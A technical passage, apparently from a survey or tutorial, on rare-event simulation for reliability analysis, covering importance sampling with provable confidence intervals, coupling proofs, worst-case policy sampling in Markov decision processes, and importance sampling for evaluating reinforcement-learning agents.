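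The spread between repetitions also does not reflect the adaptive algorithm's bias, since every repetition has it. In the example with eight full stages, averaging 100 repetitions reduces the relative error from those stages to 2.7 percent, but the bias stays at 7.2 percent without the correction.

If individual estimates vary as much as those for the chemical system, ten repetitions still leave a relative error of about 50 percent. Their distribution is also very skewed, so an interval based on the normal or Student's t distribution can still contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level.

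Repetition also cannot reveal a route to failure that every repetition misses. For the data store, there is about a 37 percent chance that ten repetitions with 100,000 runs per stage all miss the controller failure. When they do, their estimates cluster around half the true value.

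## Confidence intervals that hold by proof

In the swapped corridor, every failing run has the same weight, so the number of failures is binomial and an exact interval applies. In 2012, Barbot and colleagues designed a method that gives failing runs equal weight in models with millions of states. It requires a second, smaller Markov chain and a proof that this chain is at least as likely to fail as the original.

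### A smaller chain that fails more often

The engineer chooses a function f that maps each state of the original chain to a state of the smaller one. A numerical model checker then computes μ•, the probability of failure from each state of the smaller chain. Let v(s) be μ•(f(s)), so that v is 1 at failure and 0 once a run has ended safely. The method requires that

Σ P(s, s′) · v(s′) ≤ v(s)

for every state s, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This means that a step of the original chain never raises v on average, so a whole run doesn't either. A run ends with v = 1 if it fails and v = 0 otherwise, so the average final value is p. It follows that p is at most v(s₀), the value at the initial state.

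The proposal uses v in the same way as the zero-variance chain uses the true failure probabilities:

P′(s, s′) = P(s, s′) · v(s′)/v(s).

By the inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 1. With the remaining probability, the simulator ends the run and gives it weight 0. The intermediate values cancel over a failing run, as in the zero-variance chain, so every run has weight 0 or v(s₀).

The weighted result has mean p, so a run fails under the proposal with probability p/v(s₀). The engineer counts the failures in n runs, computes the Clopper–Pearson interval for that probability, and multiplies both endpoints by v(s₀). This method uses no normal approximation or estimated variance.

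The relative variance of one run is v(s₀)/p − 1. A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires 100 runs if v(s₀) is twice p, 900 if it is ten times p, and about 100,000 if it is a thousand times p. In his doctoral thesis, *Accélération pour le Model Checking Statistique*, Barbot (2014) writes that the method becomes useless beyond a factor of about a thousand.

Suppose the corridor had no dock and continued downwards forever. The robot would then have a one-third chance of ever climbing one position higher, so it would reach the ledge from position i with probability μ•(i) = 3^(i−10). This chain is no smaller than the original, but the formula makes a numerical solution unnecessary. Let v(i) be 3^(i−10) at positions 1 to 10 and 0 at the dock, where the original run ends. From positions 2 to 9, the average of v after one step is ¼ · 3v(i) + ¾ · v(i)/3 = v(i). From position 1 it is ¾ ·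 v(1), so the proposal ends the run there with the remaining probability of 1/4. The proposal is therefore exactly the swapped chain. If 667 of 1,000 runs fail, the 95 percent interval for the proposal's failure probability is 0.637 to 0.696. Multiplying by 3⁻⁹ gives an interval of 3.24×10⁻⁵ to 3.54×10⁻⁵ for p.

### Proving the inequality by coupling

Checking the inequality in every state would mean listing all the original states, so Barbot and colleagues compare transitions instead. For each transition of the original chain from s to t, the engineer picks a transition of the smaller chain from f(s) to some state g that has the same probability. If μ•(f(t)) ≤ μ•(g) for every such pair, then

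Σ P(s, t) · μ•(f(t)) ≤ Σ P(s, t) · μ•(g) = μ•(f(s)),

which is the required inequality.

The engineer can prove these comparisons by coupling, without computing μ•. A coupling runs two chains together so that each behaves as usual on its own, but the two may share random numbers. If the first chain has always failed by the time the second does, its failure probability is at least as high. For example, suppose two robots start at the same position and take the same steps, but only one of them stops at the dock. Whenever that robot reaches the ledge, the other does too. This proves that h(i) ≤ 3^(i−10) without algebra.

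The main example in the 2012 paper is a pair of queues in series. Customers join the first queue, move to the second, and then leave. A run starts with one customer and fails if the total reaches N before both queues are empty. In the smaller chain, the second queue holds at most R customers, and while it is full, nobody can leave the first. The function f keeps the total the same and moves any customers beyond R in the second queue back to the first.

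The two chains differ only when a customer leaves a second queue that holds more than R. In the original, the second queue still holds at least R customers afterward, so f maps the new state to one with R customers in the second queue. In the smaller chain, the departure leaves only R − 1. The total number of customers is the same, but the smaller chain has one more in the first queue.

It remains to prove that this customer makes an overflow at least as likely. Run two copies of the smaller chain with the same events, and suppose that copy A has at least as many customers as copy B both in total and in the first queue. No event can change this:

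- An arrival adds one customer to the first queue of both copies.
- A move between queues leaves the totals alone. It could put A's first queue behind only if the first queues were equal and B's move was blocked by a full second queue while A's was not. But then A would have had fewer customers in total.
- A departure could put A's total behind only if the totals were equal and B's second queue was empty while A's was not. But then A would have had fewer customers in the first queue.

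So A always overflows no later than B. The argument holds for every N and R, so one proof covers all sizes of the model.

Barbot and colleagues carried out this step by hand and suggested that theorem provers could do it. The simulator already computes the sum, so it can check the inequality in every state it visits, but only the proof covers the other states. Barbot's thesis identifies a class of systems for which a program can construct the smaller chain.

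### How the method performed

Barbot and colleagues implemented the method in their statistical model checker COSMOS and compared it with numerical model checking in PRISM. For the two queues, the times include solving the smaller chain:

| Overflow at N | States | Exact value | Estimate | Width of interval | Time, numerical | Time, COSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,201 | 0.01177 | 0.01156 | 0.00086 | 1.6 s | 37 s |
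| 500 | 251,001 | 2.06×10⁻¹² | 2.08×10⁻¹² | 0.17×10⁻¹² | 126 s | 168 s |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 2.87×10⁻²⁵ | 2.91×10⁻²⁵ | 0.25×10⁻²⁵ | 860 s | 376 s |
| 5,000 | 25 million | unknown | 7.1×10⁻¹³⁰ | 1.2×10⁻¹³⁰ | over 12 hours | 4,160 s |

The paper's headline figure is a speed-up of 10¹²⁰ over plain simulation in the last case. Nobody would use plain simulation there, so the comparison with PRISM is more informative. The new method was slower than PRISM for the small models and faster from N = 1,000.

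In the second experiment, several walkers move at random between positions 1 and 15, and failure means a majority reach position 15. When walkers i and i + 1 share a position, walker i can only move towards position 1. The smaller chain drops this rule, which makes failure more likely. The walkers are then independent and interchangeable, so the program only has to count how many are at each position. With eleven walkers, this reduces 8 trillion states to about 4.5 million.

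| Walkers | States | Exact value | Estimate | Runs | Time, numerical | Time, COSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750,000 | 1.88×10⁻⁹ | 1.94×10⁻⁹ | 18,000 | 6 s | 14 s |
| 7 | 170 million | 2.93×10⁻¹² | 2.92×10⁻¹² | 50,000 | 2,248 s | 189 s |
| 8 | 2 billion | unknown | 1.86×10⁻¹⁵ | 145,000 | out of memory | 29 minutes |
| 11 | 8 trillion | unknown | 7.90×10⁻¹⁸ | 321,000 | not reported | 19 hours |

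The Clopper–Pearson guarantee requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance, but Barbot and colleagues stopped each simulation once the interval was a tenth as wide as the estimate. Strictly speaking, the proof therefore doesn't cover their intervals, though the effect is probably small because the intervals are based on roughly a thousand failures or more.

The original chain can be infinite, as long as the smaller one is finite. In a third experiment, the first queue had no limit, and failure meant that the second queue reached N customers before it emptied. The bound v(s₀) was about 8 times the estimate for N = 25 and about 80 times the estimate for N = 1,000. For N = 1,000, 3,000 runs gave an interval as wide as the estimate.

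A fourth experiment did not work. Failure meant that the second queue filled before the first, and the smaller chain assumed that the second queue always held at least R customers. The smaller chain's failure probability was far higher than p, so failing runs remained rare under the proposal. Barbot and colleagues left open how to find a better reduction.

Barbot's thesis gives a simple example of this. A run goes to state A with probability ε and to state B otherwise. It then fails with probability 1 − ε from A and ε from B, so p is about 2ε. If the smaller chain merges A and B, the inequality requires the merged state's failure probability to be at least 1 − ε, because A's is 1 − ε. The bound is then close to 1, and only a fraction of about 2ε of the runs fail under the proposal, hardly more than in plain simulation. A reduction must therefore not merge states with very different failure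 probabilities.

If some states violate the inequality, the simulator can still scale the proposal's probabilities down so that they sum to 1. But the weights of failing runs then have no upper limit, the variance may be infinite, and the exact interval is no longer valid.

### Time limits and continuous time

With a time limit, v must also depend on the number of steps left. The program computes these values for the smaller chain backwards from the deadline, but a simulated run needs them in the opposite order. Storing them all for a limit of 10,000 steps would take 10,000 vectors, each with one number per state. *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains* (Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny) suggests keeping only every hundredth vector and recomputing the others as the simulation reaches them. This takes about 200 vectors and roughly doubles the numerical work. The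 runs in a batch advance together so they can share the recomputed values.

When events happen at random times, the method first adds steps in which nothing changes, until steps occur at the same average rate in every state. The number of steps within a fixed time then has a Poisson distribution. The failure probability is the sum, over all n, of the probability of exactly n steps times the probability of failing within n steps. The program estimates the probability of failing within n steps separately for each n that matters, then combines the intervals using this sum. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities.

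Barbot and colleagues tested this on several queues in series, where failure meant an overflow above 50 customers within 100 time units. An overflow needed at least 50 steps, and more than 206 steps were so unlikely that a crude bound was enough. They allowed an error probability of 10⁻⁶ for each of 156 values of n and 0.001 for the crude bound, or 0.001156 in total. The width of the final intervals was about a tenth of the estimated probabilities. With up to four queues, numerical model checking was again faster.

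### What an upper limit on the weights is worth

Other methods prove only an upper limit B on the weights of failing runs. Barbot's thesis describes one such variant, in which the simulator scales up the proposal's probabilities when they add up to less than 1, instead of ending some runs. The weights can then lie anywhere between 0 and v(s₀). In the corridor, this variant is the proposal that always moves up from position 1 and is swapped elsewhere. Its variance is much smaller than that of the swap, but its results are no longer binomial, so an interval with a guarantee has to come from a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded results is likely to be from its mean.

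Hoeffding's inequality uses only the limit B. With 1,000 runs and B = 3⁻⁹, it gives the variant a margin of 6.4 percent of p at 95 percent confidence. The exact interval for the swap has a margin of about 4.4 percent, so the variant appears worse despite its smaller variance. An empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance, which reduces the variant's margin to about 3.4 percent.

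The original Bernstein inequality shows how the necessary number of runs depends on B. If the results are independent and lie between 0 and B, with mean p and variance σ², the probability that their average misses p by t or more is at most

2 · exp(−nt² / (2σ² + ⅔Bt)).

Setting t = εp for a relative tolerance ε, and the whole expression equal to δ, gives

n = ln(2/δ) · [2σ²/(ε²p²) + 2B/(3εp)].

The first term contains the relative variance. The second depends only on B/p and remains even if the variance is 0. For a tolerance of 10 percent at 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 406 runs for the swap and 65 for the variant, because B is only 1.5 times p.

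Engineers often have no such limit and create one with a defensive mixture. Before each run, the simulator randomly selects either the original probabilities, with probability λ, or the proposal Q. A run ω then has probability λP(ω) + (1 − λ)Q(ω), which is at least λP(ω), so its weight is at most 1/λ. The simulator must make this selection only once per run, because repeating it at every step could multiply the weight by up to 1/λ each time.

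A defensive mixture prevents infinite variance. The second moment is at most p/λ, so the mixture needs at most about 1/λ times as many runs as plain simulation, however bad Q is. But with a limit of B = 1/λ, the second term of the formula becomes 2/(3ελp) · ln(2/δ), which is again proportional to 1/p. With λ = 0.1, the corridor needs 7.3 million runs for the same tolerance and confidence, even if the variance is 0. In a mixture of the original chain and the swap, every failing run has a weight of about 5.6×10⁻⁵, but a guarantee based only on the limit of 10 does not reflect this.

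A tighter inequality than Bernstein's would not remove the need for many runs. If Q misses a route that accounts for half of p, the mixture takes 2/(λp) runs on average to produce one run on that route. A guarantee with few runs therefore requires a proof that no failing run has a weight much larger than p, and such a proof has to use the structure of the model, as coupling does.

### Certifying a set of starting conditions

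*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a defensive mixture to test controllers. A viable initial set contains the starting conditions from which a controlled system should meet its specification. Engineers often compute this set from a simplified model, so the system may fail from some of these conditions in a more realistic simulator. The paper seeks an upper bound on the probability of failure from a starting condition drawn from the set.

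The program first explores the set and fits a statistical model that predicts where failures occur. It encloses the predicted failures in a region with flat sides. It then draws some starting conditions from this region and the rest from the original distribution, which makes up a share λ of the mixture. If s² is the sample variance of the weighted results and β the allowed error probability, then with probability at least 1 − β

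p ≤ p̂ + √(2s² · ln(2/β)/n) + 7B · ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)), where B = 1/λ.

The paper's theorem, as printed, has the last term under the square root, but its proof gives the form above. The bound holds even if the predicted region misses many failures, because the missed failures still appear in the share λ.

In a test with a simulated quadrotor, where λ was 0.85, n was one million and β was 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 0.0138. The same number of plain runs gave a bound of 0.0143, and the true value was about 0.0137. However, a failure with a probability above 1 percent isn't rare. For very rare failures, the weighted bound would have been worse than plain simulation. Its last term alone is 4×10⁻⁵ in this experiment, so the method could never have certified a smaller value, whereas a million plain runs without a failure would have certified 1.4×10⁻⁵ at the same confidence.

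### Upper bounds from a monotone failure set

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) guarantees only an upper bound on the failure probability p, which is often what a safety case needs. The system it studies takes a list of normally distributed inputs, such as how hard the car in front brakes at each moment. The paper assumes that the failure set is monotone: if some inputs cause a failure, then inputs that are at least as extreme in every respect do too. So if braking strengths of 3 and 4 are safe, every pair with a first strength up to 3 and a second up to 4 is also safe. Each safe test therefore shows that a whole box of inputs is safe. All failures lie outside these boxes, so the probability of landing outside them is at least p.

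The boxes have a jagged outline, which makes this probability hard to estimate. The program therefore trains a neural network to separate failures from safe inputs, and adjusts the network's threshold so that every input classified as safe lies inside the boxes. The network's failure region then contains every real failure. The program searches this region for its dominating points, each the most likely input in its part of the region, and centres one component of the proposal on each. If the search missed a dominating point, the proposal would have no component centred on that part of the region.

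With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting estimate is no lower than (1 − ε)p. The number of runs needed grows only as a power of ln(1/p). The theorem gives this growth rate but not the number of runs a particular system needs. If the network is poor, the bound is still valid but may be far too high.

In a two-dimensional example with a failure probability of 4.1×10⁻²⁴, the upper and lower bounds enclosed the true value. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were about half the true value, although most of them had a reported relative error below 5 percent. In a simulation of one car following another, the boxes alone produced 5,644 dominating points and the neural network produced 42. Arief and colleagues describe the car-following system as only close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply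 to it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a later paper, presents the same framework.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

All the methods that weight runs of a Markov chain assume that the engineer knows its transition probabilities. If these come from data, even an exact interval only covers the failure probability of the estimated chain. Jegourel, Wang and Sun (2019), in *Importance Sampling of Interval Markov Chains*, show how large the resulting error can be. In their example, a system enters a dangerous state with probability a. From there it fails with probability c and otherwise returns to the start, so that

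p = ac/(1 − a(1 − c)).

The true values are a = 0.0001 and c = 0.05, which gives p = 5.0×10⁻⁶. If an engineer estimates them as 0.0003 and 0.0498, the zero-variance proposal for the estimated chain gives 1.49×10⁻⁵ in every run. The confidence interval therefore has zero width around a value about three times p.

An interval Markov chain gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. Jegourel and colleagues assume that the true probabilities are fixed but unknown numbers within these ranges. They simulate only once, with one proposal, and record how often each failing run used each transition. From these counts they can calculate the estimate for any chain within the ranges. They then search at random for the chains with the lowest and highest estimates, and stop when 1,000 candidates in a row have brought no improvement. The final interval runs from the lowest estimate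 minus its usual margin of error to the highest estimate plus its margin. In the example, it is 0.25×10⁻⁵ to 2.7×10⁻⁵, which contains the true value.

They also tested a variant of the twelve-component repair benchmark in which the failure rate was known to within about 1 percent. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true failure probability in 27 of 100 experiments, and the new ones in 75, which is still far below 95 percent. The margins still use the normal approximation, and the random search may stop before it reaches the extremes. Jegourel and colleagues say that the method is not fully valid.

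Coupling can replace the random search when the effect of an uncertain probability has a known direction. Suppose the robot in the corridor slips upwards with a probability between 0.24 and 0.26. If two robots with different slip probabilities use the same random number at each step, the one with the higher probability moves up whenever the other does, so it always stays level or ahead. The failure probability therefore lies between its values at the two ends of the range, 2.1×10⁻⁵ and 5.3×10⁻⁵. Narrowing the slip probability to within 0.01 takes about 7,200 observed steps of the real robot, and the highest possible failure probability is still 2.5 times the lowest. The sampling error of 1,000 swapped runs is only about 4 percent, so further simulation would hardly narrow the range.

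## Worst-case probabilities when some choices are left open

A model can leave choices open because the engineer does not know how the environment will behave, wants to allow for an adversary, or has not yet settled part of the policy. The failure probability then depends on how the open choices are made, and it has a largest and a smallest value over all the ways of making them. The largest value matters when an unknown environment makes the choices. In this section, "policy" means any complete rule for making the open choices, including the environment's.

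Suppose an unknown environment determines whether the floor is dry or wet at each position from 1 to 9 of the corridor. The robot moves up with probability 1/4 on a dry floor, as before, and with probability 1/2 on a wet one. The failure probability is 3.4×10⁻⁵ if the floor is dry everywhere and 0.1 if it is wet everywhere, and every other policy gives a value in between. A simulator that picks dry or wet with equal probability moves the robot up with probability 3/8. This gives a failure probability of 0.0041, which is 1/25 of the maximum and 120 times the minimum. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*, point out that many tools, including PRISM's simulator and UPPAAL SMC, make open choices at random in this way, so their results can lie anywhere between the two extremes.

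### Storing a whole policy in one integer

*Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) instead draws many policies at random and estimates the failure probability under each. Storing a policy as a table would take one entry per state and lose simulation's memory advantage. A shorter description is the starting value, or seed, of a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same seed.

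If a single random number generator supplies both the open choices and the random events, each seed gives only one run, so the program can never simulate the same policy twice. With separate generators, it can fix the seed for the choices and vary the seed for the events. But then the fifth choice, for example, uses the same random number in every run, whatever state the run has reached, so the policy cannot respond to the state.

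Legay and colleagues therefore restart the generator for the choices at every step, using a hash of the policy's seed and the current state as the new starting value. The hash looks random but depends only on these two inputs, so a single integer, the seed, fixes the choice in every state. If the floor is wet at position 4 under seed 7, it is wet on every visit to position 4 in every run with that seed, though it may be dry under seed 8.

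Some properties require policies that remember the past. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the system has to leave its initial state, come back and then stay there. One action is better for leaving and another for staying, so no policy that looks only at the current state is optimal. For such cases the hash covers the whole sequence of states. It starts as the seed, and for each new value v with b bits the program replaces the hash h with

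(h · 2ᵇ + v) mod m,

where m is a large prime. The program needs only the previous hash, however long the run is.

This consistency also makes the method compatible with importance splitting. When the program copies a state, it also copies the seed, and the current hash if the policy uses history, so every copy follows the same policy as the original run. If the copies drew new choices at random, the result would describe the coin-tossing policy instead.

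### How many seeds are needed

Suppose a fraction φ of all policies is close enough to the worst case. For small φ, the calculation behind the rule of three gives the number M of random seeds needed to draw at least one of them with probability 1 − δ:

M ≈ ln(1/δ)/φ.

With φ = 10⁻³ and 95 percent confidence, this is about 3,000 seeds. The formula does not include the size of the model, but φ often depends on it. The corridor has 2⁹ = 512 policies, of which 7 have at least half the maximum failure probability, so about 220 seeds are enough to find one of them with 95 percent confidence. With the ledge at position 20, only 19 of 524,288 policies meet that threshold, and finding one with the same confidence takes about 83,000 seeds.

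This is because the hash chooses independently in each state. If a bad policy has to make one particular choice out of two in each of k states, then φ is 2⁻ᵏ. With ten such states, finding one takes about 3,000 seeds. With thirty, it takes about 3.2 billion, or three quarters of all 32-bit integer seeds.

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to find the best trade-offs between several goals. This problem appears in one of its benchmarks, where a person carries bottles from one place to another and may drop one whenever they carry more than one. One of the best policies is to carry a single bottle on every trip, but a policy picked by a random seed is unlikely to do this every time. For the largest version, with 40.6 million states, the worst point on the estimated trade-off curve was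 off by a factor of 43 to 117, depending on the settings. For a small decision tree with only five or ten choices per run, the factor was at most 1.08.

An engineer can make consistent policies more common by hashing only part of the state. If the hash leaves out the robot's position, each seed makes the whole corridor either wet or dry, and half of all seeds give the worst case. The search then covers fewer policies, so this helps only if they include the worst ones.

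### Why the bound is one-sided

The failure probability under any sampled policy is a lower bound on the maximum failure probability. Sampling can therefore show that a system is unsafe, but not that it is safe. The lowest probability found is an upper bound on the minimum. Both bounds are subject to the usual statistical error.

If none of 3,000 seeds produces a policy above some limit, the engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.1 percent of all seeds do, provided the individual estimates are accurate. This does not help against an adversary, who can choose a policy from that 0.1 percent.

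More sampling doesn't remove this limitation in any finite time. In 2026, D'Argenio and colleagues described a program that draws batches of policies indefinitely. The first batch gets a fraction f of the total error probability α, the second gets a fraction f of the remainder, and so on, so the shares never add up to more than α. The bounds from policies already found are valid whenever the user stops. The bounds on what any policy could achieve become valid only once the program has drawn every optimal policy, and the user cannot tell when that has happened. D'Argenio and colleagues note that computing the chance of drawing an optimal policy would require essentially solving the original problem.

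The model's structure can sometimes provide the missing bound. In the corridor, a coupling argument shows that a wet floor is never safer than a dry one, so the all-wet policy is the worst and no sampling is needed to find it.

### Smart sampling

Simple sampling spends as many runs on harmless policies as on dangerous ones. The smart sampling algorithm of 2014 starts with a budget of B runs per round and shifts them towards the seeds that look worst:

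1. It tests √B seeds with √B runs each. The highest observed share of failures is a rough estimate p̂ of the maximum.
2. It tests B · p̂ new seeds with 1/p̂ runs each, and keeps every seed that produced at least one failure.
3. It divides another B runs equally among the remaining seeds, discards the half with the fewest failures, and repeats this step until the estimates are precise enough.

With B = 100,000, the first step tests 317 seeds with 317 runs each. If p̂ is 0.2, the second step tests 20,000 seeds with only five runs each. This division is meant to make the following product large:

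[1 − (1 − φ)ᴹ] · [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ].

The first factor is the chance that at least one of M seeds gives a near-worst policy. The second is the chance that at least one of N runs of such a policy fails, where p is the policy's failure probability.

For a wireless network protocol, smart sampling needed 1.2 million runs per result, while simple sampling needed about 270 million. In another test, on a model with about 5×10¹⁶ states, the estimated minimum probabilities for two time limits were 0.496 and 0.745, and the true values were 0.5 and 0.75. But for a self-stabilising protocol, with 100,000 runs per round, the estimates missed the true extremes by more than the statistical margin of 0.01. D'Argenio and colleagues explain that the method performs poorly when very few policies are near the optimum.

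None of these probabilities was rare. If even the worst policy fails only once in a million runs, the first step produces no failures at least 90 percent of the time. The estimate p̂ is then 0, so there is no way to calculate how many runs the second step should use. Making both factors of the product 0.95 takes about 3/φ seeds with 3/p runs each. For φ = 10⁻³ and p = 10⁻⁵, that is 900 million runs just to observe a failure under a near-worst policy. Splitting reduces the runs per seed but not the number of seeds. At 9,000 runs for each policy, as in the original corridor, 3,000 seeds would still take 27 million runs.

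### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose 1,000 policies all have the same failure probability, and the program estimates each with a relative error of 10 percent. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest estimate is on average 32 percent too high. With plain simulation and few failures, the bias is much larger. If every policy has p = 10⁻⁵ and gets 10,000 runs, about five of the 1,000 policies fail at least twice. In 99 percent of such experiments, the largest estimate is at least 2×10⁻⁴, or twenty times the true value.

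The published results for smart sampling show a small bias of this kind. In a model of a computer virus that chooses which machine to attack next, the estimated maximum probabilities were up to 0.0083 too high but never more than 0.00012 too low. No policy can exceed the true maximum, so the excess must be statistical error. The error stayed within the allowed margin of 0.01, but that margin is too wide for rare failures.

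One remedy is to require a higher confidence level for each estimate. For M independent intervals, one per policy, to all be correct with probability 0.95, each needs a confidence level of 0.95 to the power 1/M, which is known as the Šidák correction. The number of runs per policy then grows only with the logarithm of M. For yes-or-no runs with an absolute error of 0.01 and 99 percent overall confidence, Legay and colleagues' version needs 26,492 runs for a single policy and 67,937 runs per policy for 4,000 policies.

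With splitting, however, the correction relies on the normal approximation in the tails, where it is least reliable. For 1,000 policies and 95 percent confidence, each interval has to extend 4.05 standard deviations from the estimate instead of 1.96. If the estimator is skewed, its error can exceed 4.05 standard deviations far more often than it would under a normal distribution.

The other remedy is to use one set of runs to choose the policy that appears worst, and new runs to estimate its failure probability. The choice then cannot bias the estimate, and the engineer needs an interval for only one policy. If another policy is actually worse, the lower end of the interval is still a valid lower bound on the maximum, though a weaker one.

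### Combining sampled policies with splitting in modes

The statistical model checker modes can apply importance splitting to each sampled policy. It derives the importance function automatically and chooses the levels before it draws the seeds. For the experiments below, Budde and colleagues used a two-phase method instead of smart sampling. In this method, modes estimates the probability under every sampled policy once, selects the policies with the lowest and highest estimates, and estimates the probabilities for those two again with new runs.

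Their rare-event test is a database with six clusters of R + 2 discs and R copies of each type of processor and disc controller. The database fails when R components of one type, or R discs in one cluster, are down. A single repairer chooses freely which component to repair next. One disc, one processor and one controller are down at the start, and the question is how likely the database is to fail before they are repaired. The program drew 20 seeds and used 240 threads, with a time limit of one hour:

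| R | Coin-tossing policy | Lowest of 20 seeds | Highest of 20 seeds | Time for the seeds, plain | Time for the seeds, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 to 0.018 | 0.014 to 0.017 | 0.015 to 0.019 | 4 s | 31 s |
| 3 | 1.0 to 1.3×10⁻⁴ | 0.79 to 0.96×10⁻⁴ | 1.3 to 1.6×10⁻⁴ | 181 s | 26 s |
| 4 | 0.93 to 1.1×10⁻⁶ | 0.63 to 0.76×10⁻⁶ | 1.3 to 1.6×10⁻⁶ | over 1 hour | 221 s |
| 5 | 1.1 to 1.3×10⁻⁸ | 0.62 to 0.76×10⁻⁸ | 1.6 to 2.0×10⁻⁸ | over 1 hour | 3,072 s |

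The ranges are nominal 95 percent confidence intervals based on the normal approximation. From R = 3 onward, the lowest and highest intervals no longer overlap, so the order of repairs matters. For R = 4, splitting took 13 seconds for the coin-tossing policy alone, so 20 seeds took about 17 times as long.

The true range is probably much wider. Twenty seeds have a 95 percent chance of finding a near-worst policy only if at least 14 percent of all policies are near-worst. Reijsbergen and colleagues tested Path-ZVA on a database model that is similar to this one but differs in its details. In that model, giving discs priority made failure about eight times as likely as giving processors priority. A random seed is very unlikely to follow either rule in every state.

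A second experiment allows a direct check, because numerical model checking can compute the true extremes. Three stations communicate over a wireless network, and an adversary decides whether one of the links drops messages. These probabilities are not rare, so modes used about 60,000 plain runs per seed:

| Event within four rounds | True range | 100 seeds | 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol fails | 0.028 to 0.472 | 0.041 to 0.363 | 0.033 to 0.383 |
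| Station 1 goes offline | 0.026 to 0.269 | 0.030 to 0.189 | 0.028 to 0.242 |
| Station 2 goes offline | 0 to 0.424 | 0.000 to 0.309 | 0.000 to 0.327 |

The statistical margin was about 0.006, but with 1,000 seeds the highest probabilities found were still 10 to 23 percent below the true maxima. Running 100 seeds took 59 minutes on one thread, and running 1,000 seeds took 5 minutes on 320 threads.

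An engineer with a fixed total number of runs also has to choose between more seeds and more runs per seed. In the 2026 benchmarks, 3,333 initial policies with 30 runs each usually gave better results than 100 policies with 1,000 runs each. This result does not apply to rare failures, because 30 plain runs would almost never include one.

### Learning a bad policy instead of sampling one

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, training searches for the policy most likely to fail. In the corridor, a wet floor at any position makes failure more likely regardless of the floor elsewhere, so a learner can find this worst policy by improving one position at a time. A sampler, by contrast, has to draw all nine choices correctly at once. It can't improve a promising seed by changing it slightly,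 because the hash turns even a small change into an unrelated policy.

Rare failures also make learning difficult. If only failures earn a reward, the learner has nothing to learn from until the first failure occurs. It may also settle on a policy that is only locally the worst. D'Argenio and colleagues make this criticism of a 2012 method by David Henriques and others, which favours the actions that occur most often in successful runs. They add that the method's repeated statistical tests will eventually produce a wrong answer unless the program corrects for the number of tests.

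Learning methods that keep a table need memory for every state they visit, while a sampled policy needs one integer. A neural network can replace the table, but it only approximates the best choice in each state.

Any search method finds a policy whose failure probability is only a lower bound on the maximum. Once the policy is fixed, the system is an ordinary Markov chain, and the engineer can estimate its failure probability with new runs, using importance sampling or splitting if necessary. Some methods combine learning with numerical model checking to get guarantees about the maximum itself. Budde and colleagues cite one by Tomáš Brázdil and others that gradually improves a partial policy, but its worst-case memory use grows in proportion to the number of states.

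## Learned failure predictors for reinforcement-learning agents

A tester can often start a trained agent from any initial conditions x, such as the shape of a racetrack or the pose of a humanoid body. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studies this setting, where the tester neither sees nor controls the randomness that the agent and its environment then add. Importance sampling can therefore change how often each start occurs, but not the probabilities of the steps that follow.

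Let P(x) be the probability of start x in normal use, and let f(x) be the probability that a run from x fails. The overall failure probability is p = Σ P(x) · f(x). A failure predictor f̂ is a learned approximation of f. Drawing a start and evaluating f̂ takes little computation, while running the agent takes a lot, so the aim is to use f̂ to choose which starts to run the agent from.

### Why the best proposal uses a square root

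Suppose the tester draws starts from a proposal Q instead of P. Let C be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and let W = P(x)/Q(x) be its weight. The weighted result CW has mean p. Since C² = C, and C has mean f(x) for runs from x, the second moment is

E′[(CW)²] = Σ P(x)² · f(x)/Q(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the probabilities Q(x) add up to 1,

Σ P(x)² · f(x)/Q(x) ≥ M², where M = Σ P(x) · √f(x).

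The two sides are equal exactly when Q(x) = P(x) · √f(x)/M. The best proposal therefore multiplies the probability of each start by the square root of its failure probability. If two starts are equally likely under P and one is 10,000 times as likely to fail, it should get only 100 times as many runs.

If starts are weighted by f itself, the weight of a run is p/f(x), and the second moment is p times the share of starts that can fail. When every start can fail, however rarely, the second moment is p, the same as in plain simulation, so the weighting does not reduce the variance. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on testing language models, gives f as the variance-minimising choice. That is correct only if all starts that can fail are equally likely to do so, as in a deterministic system, where f is always 0 or 1 and therefore equals its square root.

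### How much a perfect predictor can save

Suppose 0.1 percent of starts are risky and fail with probability 10⁻², while the rest fail with probability 10⁻⁶. Then p is about 1.1×10⁻⁵, and the risky starts account for 91 percent of it. Even if the tester knows f exactly, the savings are modest:

| Starts drawn in proportion to | Share of runs from risky starts | Runs for 10 percent relative error |
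|---|---|---|
| P (plain simulation) | 0.1 percent | 9.1 million |
| P · f | 91 percent | 9.1 million |
| P · √f | 9.1 percent | 1.0 million |

The best proposal cuts the number of runs only about ninefold. If the ordinary starts never failed, the same calculation would give about a thousandfold reduction. The actual reduction is much smaller because 9 percent of p comes from the ordinary starts, where no choice of x makes failure likely.

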